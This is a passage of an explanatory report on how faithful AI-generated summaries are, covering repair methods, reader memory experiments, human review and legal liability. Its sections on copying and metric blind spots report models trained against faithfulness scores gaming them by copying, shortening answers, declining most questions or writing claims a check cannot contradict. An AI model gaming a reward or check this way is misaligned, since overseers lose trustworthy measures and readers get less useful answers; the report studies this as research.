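A system can also generate several drafts, score each with a faithfulness detector, and publish the best, since the most probable draft isn't necessarily faithful. If each draft has an independent chance *q* of being faithful, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts is faithful is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.7 and four drafts, that is about 99%. The real benefit is smaller, because drafts from the same model often share mistakes and the detector may choose the wrong draft.

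### Correcting a draft claim by claim

An advantage of correction is that it works on any summarizer's output. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) describes FactEdit, an early system trained on human-written summaries in which phrases had been replaced with plausible but mostly wrong ones. It learned to restore the originals. On summaries by nine older models, FactEdit raised one automatic score by an average of about 11 points for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 31 points for XSum. On larger sets of summaries by BART, it raised neither of two scores by more than 2 points. It also often rewrote correct summaries, which could add new errors.

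Recent systems usually check individual claims. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one such system on 916 responses that a detector had flagged, including 204 summaries. A language model estimated whether the source supported each claim. The system then deleted each doubtful claim, replaced it with text from the source, or rewrote it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system could delete the claim.

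One summary stated, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date.

| Repair | Result for this claim | Summaries still judged to contain unsupported content | Claims kept in all 916 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 88.7% | 100% |
| Delete | Nothing left | 40.7% | 62.0% |
| Replace | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | 45.6% | 71.6% |
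| Rewrite | "She could face 15 years in prison." | 47.5% | 79.3% |

The measured rates of unsupported content are probably overestimates, because the LLM judge also found such content in 74% of the unrepaired responses that human annotators had considered clean. But two other judges ranked the three repairs in the same order across all 916 responses.

The claim-checking model also raised many false alarms. Of the flagged claims that the researchers could compare with human labels, only 40% contained text people had marked as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the responses in which people had found no errors.

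Such edits can introduce errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) followed 59 real hallucinations through repeated correction. The system corrected 38, narrowed 8 and made harmful changes to 4, while the other 9 were unresolved or had mixed results. In another 15 cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it as an error. The process stops when the checker no longer rejects anything, but a claim may pass only because it has become vague.

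A good detector still helps a model revise its summaries. Seethakantha and colleagues found 29 hallucinations in clinical summaries written by Llama 3.1 8B. There were 31 after the model revised them without a detector, and 22 when a detector guided the revisions.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that makes the smallest possible edits to suspect claims, to limit the damage that corrections can do. The system checks claims against Wikipedia and the web as well as the source. This can catch mistakes in the source, but it may also approve true statements that the source doesn't include.

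### Linking each sentence to its evidence

Linking each summary sentence to its source sentences makes errors easier to find, though it doesn't correct them. In *Summarization Programs*, Saha, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made these links through a tree of simple steps, each of which shortened a sentence, paraphrased it, or merged two into one. A reader could see which step introduced a mistake, for example by merging two unrelated sentences.

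The researchers first searched for trees that would reproduce human-written summaries. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the summaries from these trees scored 40 out of 100 on ROUGE-2, which measures shared two-word sequences. Models that learned to build trees for new articles scored lower on ROUGE than the best ordinary summarizers. But in a small test, people who had seen some of a model's trees became better at predicting how it would build others.

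Current products usually just add links to web pages, but the study of Google's AI Overviews found that the linked pages may not support the claim. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also cites 2023 research by Liu's team, which found that AI search answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to readers.

### A test on clinical trials

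*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested whether giving models extra medical literature makes their summaries of clinical trials more faithful. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized the registry records of 200 completed trials, of which 146 were on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. Each model wrote three summaries of every record, one for healthcare providers, one for patients, and one for the insurers and other organizations that pay for treatment, for a total of 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. Williams instructed the models to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data.

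One person scored 51 of the summaries on six dimensions. A 3 meant fully faithful, a 2 meant a minor problem, and a 1 meant a clear violation.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Correct numbers, such as percentages and effect sizes | 2.29 |
| Outcome coverage | No important results missing | Above 2.29 |
| Risk and safety | Side effects reported accurately and in proportion | Above 2.29 |
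| Statistical integrity | Correct statements about statistical significance and uncertainty | 2.73 |
| Unsupported claims | Nothing that goes beyond the trial's data | 1.55 |
| Selective reporting | A fair balance of good and bad results | 2.71 |

An average of 1.55 means that at least 23 of the 51 summaries contained a clearly unsupported claim, even though the prompts had forbidden such claims. Scores were broadly similar across the three models and the three audiences, although unsupported claims were slightly more of a problem in summaries for patients.

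Williams then gave the models ten abstracts of related medical papers with each record. Software chose the abstracts by similarity in meaning, with a bonus for papers that mentioned the same drugs or diseases. The models could use the abstracts only as background. They wrote another 1,800 summaries, and a small entailment model compared every sentence in both sets of summaries with the trial record.

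| Model | Average entailment before | Change with abstracts | Change in contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.160 | +0.0079 | −0.0100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.165 | +0.0147 | −0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.251 | +0.0141 | −0.0029 |

Across all summaries, average entailment rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences the software rated as supported rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about one more sentence in every 77. Both gains are statistically significant but tiny.

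It is also unclear whether the main problem, unsupported claims, improved. In the 51 summaries with human scores, average entailment had almost no correlation with the score for unsupported claims (−0.06). Nobody scored the new summaries by hand. The abstracts contained many facts that were missing from the trial records, so they could even have led to more unsupported claims that the software didn't detect.

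The software's list of drugs and diseases ended in December 2020 and covered only 57% of the abstracts. An early version that relied on this list alone found no papers on pembrolizumab, a widely used cancer drug. A more current list might help more, but a better way to measure unsupported claims is needed first.

### Copying more or saying less

A faithfulness score can rise without any improvement in the sentences a model writes itself. Pham and colleagues show why with a simple formula for the share of supported sentences:

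*R* = *s*ₐ + *ρ*(*s*_c − *s*ₐ)

Here *s*ₐ is the share of sentences the model wrote itself that the source supports, *s*_c is the same share for copied sentences, and *ρ* is the proportion of sentences that are copied. In one collection with human labels, *s*ₐ was 87.8% and *s*_c was 98.1%. At those rates, a model that increased its copying from 20% to 80% of sentences would raise its score from 90% to 96% without making the sentences it writes itself any more reliable.

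When the researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B to answer questions from supplied passages, with *R* as the reward, the score rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. But the share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and a measure of correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When they penalized copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

Rewarding only sentences that were supported, not copied, and more informative than the question produced better results. Across 20 combinations of model and test collection, the median improvement was 38% fewer errors in the models' own sentences and 46% more supported sentences. The experiments tested answers, not summaries, but a summarizer trained with the same reward could learn the same shortcuts.

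Preference training for summaries seems to have a milder version of this problem. When ChatGPT compared overall quality on XSum articles, it preferred the new summaries to the original ones in only 42% of cases for Ye and colleagues' Llama model and 39% for the DeepSeek model. The new summaries left out details that might have been wrong. Deleting claims has a similar effect, and Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a repair system can score arbitrarily well on a hallucination measure by deleting more.

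### Learning a metric's blind spots

Training a model against an automatic check can also teach it to make errors that the check misses. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a check that counted an answer as faithful if nothing in it contradicted the source. Answers based on retrieved documents scored about 0.90 out of 1, while answers written without documents scored 0.978, because they had no source to contradict. A model trained on that score could learn to write about things the source never mentions.

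Other checks respond to style. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) shows that adding phrases with no factual content can raise a summary's factuality score.

Combining checks helps if they have different weaknesses. When Ye and colleagues used only one of their two checks, Llama's summaries sometimes became less faithful, and its AlignScore on XSum fell from 86.1 to as low as 84.3. When they used both and dropped the pairs on which the checks disagreed, the score reached 88.7 in the best setup. But two checks can still miss the same errors. Blind human counts, like those in the study of discharge instructions, are therefore better evidence of improvement than a higher score on the check used in training.

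### Omission, slant and stereotype

Most of these methods address only what a summary states. Removing unsupported training summaries, rewarding entailment, keeping generation close to the source, selecting the best-supported draft and adding links would not prevent a summary of the sleeping-pill trial from leaving out the dizziness. Neither would claim-by-claim correction, which could also create new omissions by deleting other claims.

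Some systems check for missing information. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to revise summaries using combined feedback on unsupported statements, missing key facts and unnecessary detail. They point out that deleting a whole sentence to fix a small error can remove important information, so it may be better to replace only the wrong phrase. Someone still has to decide which facts are key, and a list of the main findings might omit a side effect.

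None of the methods corrects political slant in a summary whose statements are all supported. Xie and Ni note that heavy rewriting can change the emphasis of a news story while fixing its facts, so correction can even introduce slant.

The methods also miss stereotypes that involve no unsupported statement, such as Gemma's milder descriptions of women's care needs.

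## Effects on readers, human review and responsibility

A faulty summary does most of its harm when someone believes it. Recent experiments have tested how wrong or slanted summaries change what people remember, think and choose. Some results also cast doubt on the usual safeguard of having a person check the summary before anyone relies on it.

### Memory of an event

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) ran the most direct test in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They began with two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. One clip showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The researchers prompted the models for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation.

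According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries of the clip left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed in advance. Each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and in one the pedestrian never stepped into the road. Sixty percent of the summaries added material that was not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles.

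These error rates don't apply to summaries of text. A model summarizing a video has to recognize the collision first, whereas a written accident report already contains the words "the car hit the pedestrian". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate on Vectara's text leaderboard in late 2025, yet at least nine of its ten video summaries omitted the crash.

Two clips and one prompt are also too few to estimate a general error rate for video. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) assessed summaries of 120 clips and found better but still poor results. About 64% of the summaries included every legally relevant event, 55% were free of factual errors, and 37.5% met both standards.

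In the second part of their study, Sim and colleagues recruited US adults online, showed each of them one of the clips, and gave them a written summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. The participants then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video, such as which sign the car had approached. The analysis covers the 328 people who finished both sessions and passed the attention checks.

All the summaries came from ChatGPT, but the researchers edited them so that the sign either matched the video or didn't. They told some participants that AI had written the text and others that a professional transcriber had. Khusainov (2026), in an article for the Russian site Medical Insider, gives these results:

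| Question and summary | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sign, after an accurate summary | 83.6% |
| The sign, after a misleading summary | 44.8% |
| The sign, after a misleading summary labeled as AI | 46.3% |
| The sign, after a misleading summary labeled as human | 43.4% |
| The other 11 questions, on average | 91.4% |

Readers answered correctly more often after an accurate summary than after a misleading one, by 38.8 percentage points, and their odds of a correct answer were about 6.3 times as high. The difference between the two labels could be due to chance. The researchers found no significant link between the effect and how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots.

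The result fits older research on the misinformation effect, in which information that people receive after an event changes what they report about it. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car accident and then misled some of them about a stop or yield sign. Across the series of experiments, which had 1,242 participants, misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it right after the slides. Sim and colleagues presented it just before the test, so people who read a wrong summary soon after an event may be less affected by it.

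The gap may also overstate the harm compared with reading no summary, because the accurate version reminded people of the right answer. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the summary replaced a memory, since some participants may have missed the sign and relied on the text. Either way, the false detail would end up in a witness statement.

This half of the study applies to written summaries much better than the first half does, because the participants read text. It applies most clearly to people who took part in an event, such as a meeting, and later read a recap. It is less clear what happens when the source was itself a text. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which misleading summaries of articles produced only slightly more false memories than honest ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With 36 people in each group,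 the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Chatbots that introduced the same kind of misinformation in conversation produced more false memories than static text did, according to the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers work.

Accounts of that experiment differ on whether misleading summaries also weakened true memories. Deccan Herald reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, said readers of misleading summaries or chats retained less of the real information. According to PsyPost, the difference for summaries was again too small to rule out chance.

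### Opinions and purchases

Most people read summaries of things they haven't seen, so they can't check them from memory. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Spiro's team showed 2,004 people mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that emphasized either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than people who saw none.

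The experiment shows that emphasis can move opinion without an obvious false statement. It doesn't show how long the change lasts, because the researchers measured what people reported in a single session. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The effect varied with people's familiarity with the issue and their trust in AI, whereas Sim and colleagues found no link between trust and the effect on memory.

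Product summaries can also change buying decisions. Alessa and colleagues, who measured how often summaries change the tone of reviews, asked people whether they would buy the products. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said yes 83.7% of the time after reading positive summaries and 52.3% after reading the original reviews. These were stated intentions rather than actual purchases. A typical summary would probably raise sales less than the positive ones tested, because the most common change of tone the team found in review summaries was from positive to neutral.

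Shoppers may not notice the influence of AI summaries. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of 278 shoppers, found that the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as shoppers ranked it first.

The same paper cites work by Govers and colleagues, who found that readers of summaries of social media discussions wrongly saw polarized threads as balanced. Showing what percentage of commenters agreed with a view made readers more likely to conform to the majority. If a council summarizes comments on a library closure, leaving out the percentages may lead residents to misjudge how divided the town is, but including them may lead some residents to side with the larger group.

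There is less evidence on overconfident wording. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues found that laypeople rate broad, unhedged conclusions as more credible than most scientists do. A summary that turns "may help" into "helps" would therefore probably also change some decisions, but the study measured how people rated single sentences, not what they did afterwards.

### Do readers open the source?

A link to the source protects only readers who follow it, and few do. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

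Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which would need fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries didn't necessarily cause the whole gap. That doesn't explain the 1% figure as easily, which means that almost nobody checked the cited page on the spot. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found a year later that the cited pages didn't support about one claim in nine.

People who rely on summaries may also learn less. *Research Summary*, a page for teachers, describes seven studies with more than 10,000 participants in which people learned less from summaries by language models than from searching the web themselves, even when the summaries included real links. The page attributes the difference to readers of summaries not having to sort and weigh sources themselves.

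### What summaries save

The comparison with a web search is fair only for people who would otherwise have searched. Someone who would never read a 60-page council report learns more from a decent two-paragraph summary than from nothing, as does a patient who can't follow a medical paper. None of the experiments above included a group that received no information, so they can't show how large this benefit is.

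Machine-written summaries do not always save time. In *'What did the Robot do in my Absence?'* (2024), 30 people answered questions about what robots had encountered while working unsupervised. Summaries tailored to the question helped them answer more accurately than raw video alone, but the task took longer. Participants could still play the full video, which may explain the extra time. In a randomized trial reported in *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams and colleagues found that software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio did not make officers faster.

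Both tests used older models, and neither covers the most common case, in which someone reads a summary instead of the full text. This saves time, but only if the reader trusts the summary enough not to open the original.

Human summaries also contain errors. The journalists in Maynez and colleagues' 2020 study sometimes misrepresented their articles, though less often than the machines did. People were still slightly more accurate than the large models that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested in 2026, and the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* widened conclusions less than older models did. But these writers were professionals or had careful instructions. A tired social worker summarizing a file at the end of a shift may do worse, and nobody seems to have compared such summaries with those of current models on the same records.

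A person's mistake is no safer for the reader than a machine's. In the memory experiment, a wrong sign harmed participants' memory about as much when they thought a human transcriber had written the text. The risk to readers depends on how often each kind of writer makes mistakes and who notices them.

### Why a human check can fail

In January 2026, a police department in Heber City, Utah, explained why its software had written a report saying that an officer turned into a frog. A body camera had recorded *The Princess and the Frog* playing on a television in the background, and the software included material from the film in the report. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) reports that the department kept using AI and added more review.

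That error was easy to catch because it was absurd. The blog contrasts it with a report in which a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it. The wrong word could suggest that he was going for a gun, and it would look normal to a sergeant reading the report at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The argument that plausible errors are harder to catch is not based on measurements here, but other evidence supports it.

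People miss errors even when they have the source and checking is their whole task, as Zhang, Feng and Zhou found with the annotators of summarization benchmarks. Experts may also accept a model's suggestions without much revision, as they did in a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues cited in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). Such light editing leaves little room for catching subtle errors, though it isn't proof of carelessness, since the suggestions may have been good.

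A checker who hasn't read the source can only judge whether the summary sounds plausible, so they may notice an absurd claim or a wrong year but not an omission. For example, a manager who saw only one of the milder summaries of women's care records in Rickman's study would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Checking a summary against its source takes time, which the software was supposed to save. Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to write a report, and a program drafts it in seconds. Skimming the draft for 5 minutes saves her 25, but checking it against the 40-minute recording takes 10 minutes longer than writing the report herself. Unless her department allows time for checking, she will probably skim.

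Officers, doctors and social workers can also check a draft against their own memory, because they were there. The memory experiment bears most closely on this kind of check. Its participants had seen the accident a day or two earlier, and after reading a wrong summary fewer than half identified the sign correctly. Sim and colleagues conclude that AI's mistakes may instead distort the memories of the people who are supposed to correct them. The effect may be smaller at work, because the participants were not trained officers, had watched a cartoon crash with nothing at stake, and weren't looking for mistakes.

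A few changes would probably make review more effective. An officer could note down the main facts from memory before opening the draft, then compare the two. Reviewers with little time could check only the statements that would matter most in court, such as where a suspect's hand went, against the recording. An organization could also plant errors in some drafts to measure how many its reviewers catch, removing any they miss before filing. Without such a test, it could have a person review every report and still not know how often errors get through. If 10% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch half of those, one report in 20 is still filed with a serious error.

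### Who should answer for the harm?

Suppose a council uses software to summarize care records. The record for Mrs. Hughes, who is 81, states that she can't climb her stairs, but the summary describes her as managing well. A social worker approves the summary, a manager refuses Mrs. Hughes extra help because of it, and she falls.

The developer is most plausibly the cause, since its model wrote the sentence. It is also the only party that can retrain the model, and it can see when a fault that looks like an isolated mistake to each customer recurs across thousands of them. Its defense is that it never saw Mrs. Hughes's record and may not have known that a council would use a general-purpose model to decide who gets care.

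The council did know that. It chose the product, and it could have tested several models on its own records, as Rickman did, before any of them affected a resident. It also decides how many cases each social worker handles in a day. If the workload makes proper checking impossible, the council is more at fault than the social worker who ran out of time.

The social worker signed the summary, and people outside the council need to be able to rely on her signature. She may also have met Mrs. Hughes. Holding her responsible is fair if she had the record, the time to read it and the authority to reject the draft. If she lacked any of these, her signature mostly shifts blame away from the people who set up the system.

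The remaining party is the manager, who read the summary and could have asked for the record. It is usually hard to blame readers, because a summary is meant to save them from reading the original, and a general warning like Apple's doesn't identify which sentence to doubt. It is easier to blame someone making a serious decision about another person. Mrs. Hughes may never have seen the summary.

Responsibility should therefore fall mainly on the council and the developer, who can prevent future errors as well as this one, although the law does not yet divide responsibility this clearly.

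### Defamation and AI search summaries

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Under US law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, such as a user's post. Whether it covers text that a model writes is disputed.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that whether the protection applies depends on how the system works. A search engine that only quotes other websites has a better claim to it than one that writes new sentences, so the difference between extractive and abstractive summaries has legal consequences. GPT-3.5 wrongly stated that Lemley, one of the three, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, possibly because he has written articles on the subject.

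A public figure who sues for defamation in the US must also show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is harder to prove when a language model wrote the statement, because a model has no knowledge in the legal sense and a court has to look at what people at the company knew. A company that keeps producing a falsehood after receiving a complaint about it is presumably in a weaker position than one that has never heard of it.

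Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability for companies whose models produce harmful falsehoods. Immunity would give companies less reason to prevent these falsehoods, while broad liability could punish even companies that had taken sensible precautions. The researchers want the law to reward specific technical measures that make models more reliable.

In July 2026, Google lost its bid to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets the case go ahead but does not establish that Google defamed him.

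A German court held Google legally liable for false claims in AI Overviews, its search summaries, as MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June. Google is challenging the ruling, so it may not stand. If it does, the small links beside an overview won't be enough to pass responsibility to the cited websites, at least in Germany.

Google's best-known recent court victory over AI Overviews came in lawsuits about lost visitors and revenue, not the accuracy of the overviews. The plaintiffs were Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that Judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google because their claims rested on an expectation, not an agreement. The judge accepted that the feature may reduce traffic to websites but found no breach of antitrust law, according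 to MobileSyrup's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026).

Most harmful summaries are not defamatory, so successful defamation suits would not address them. A summary that omits a drug's side effects defames nobody, and neither does one that makes a woman sound healthier than she is. People harmed by such errors would usually have to prove negligence, which is difficult when they never see the summary.

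### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent harm by assigning separate duties to developers and to the organizations that use their systems. The strictest duties apply to uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These include tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence and tools that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. An ordinary news or email summarizer isn't on the list, but a summarizer could be covered if it is part of one of these tools.

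Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 doesn't mention time to read the source, but oversight would hardly be effective without it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

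Article 50 covers a wider range of text. An organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. For example, a newspaper that posts machine-written summaries of council meetings would have to label them. But the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act doesn't define how thorough the review has to be, so an editor who skims the summary without looking at the minutes might meet the requirement. Disclosure may not protect readers much. In the memory experiment, people who knew that AI had written the summary were misled about as often as those who thought a person had written it.
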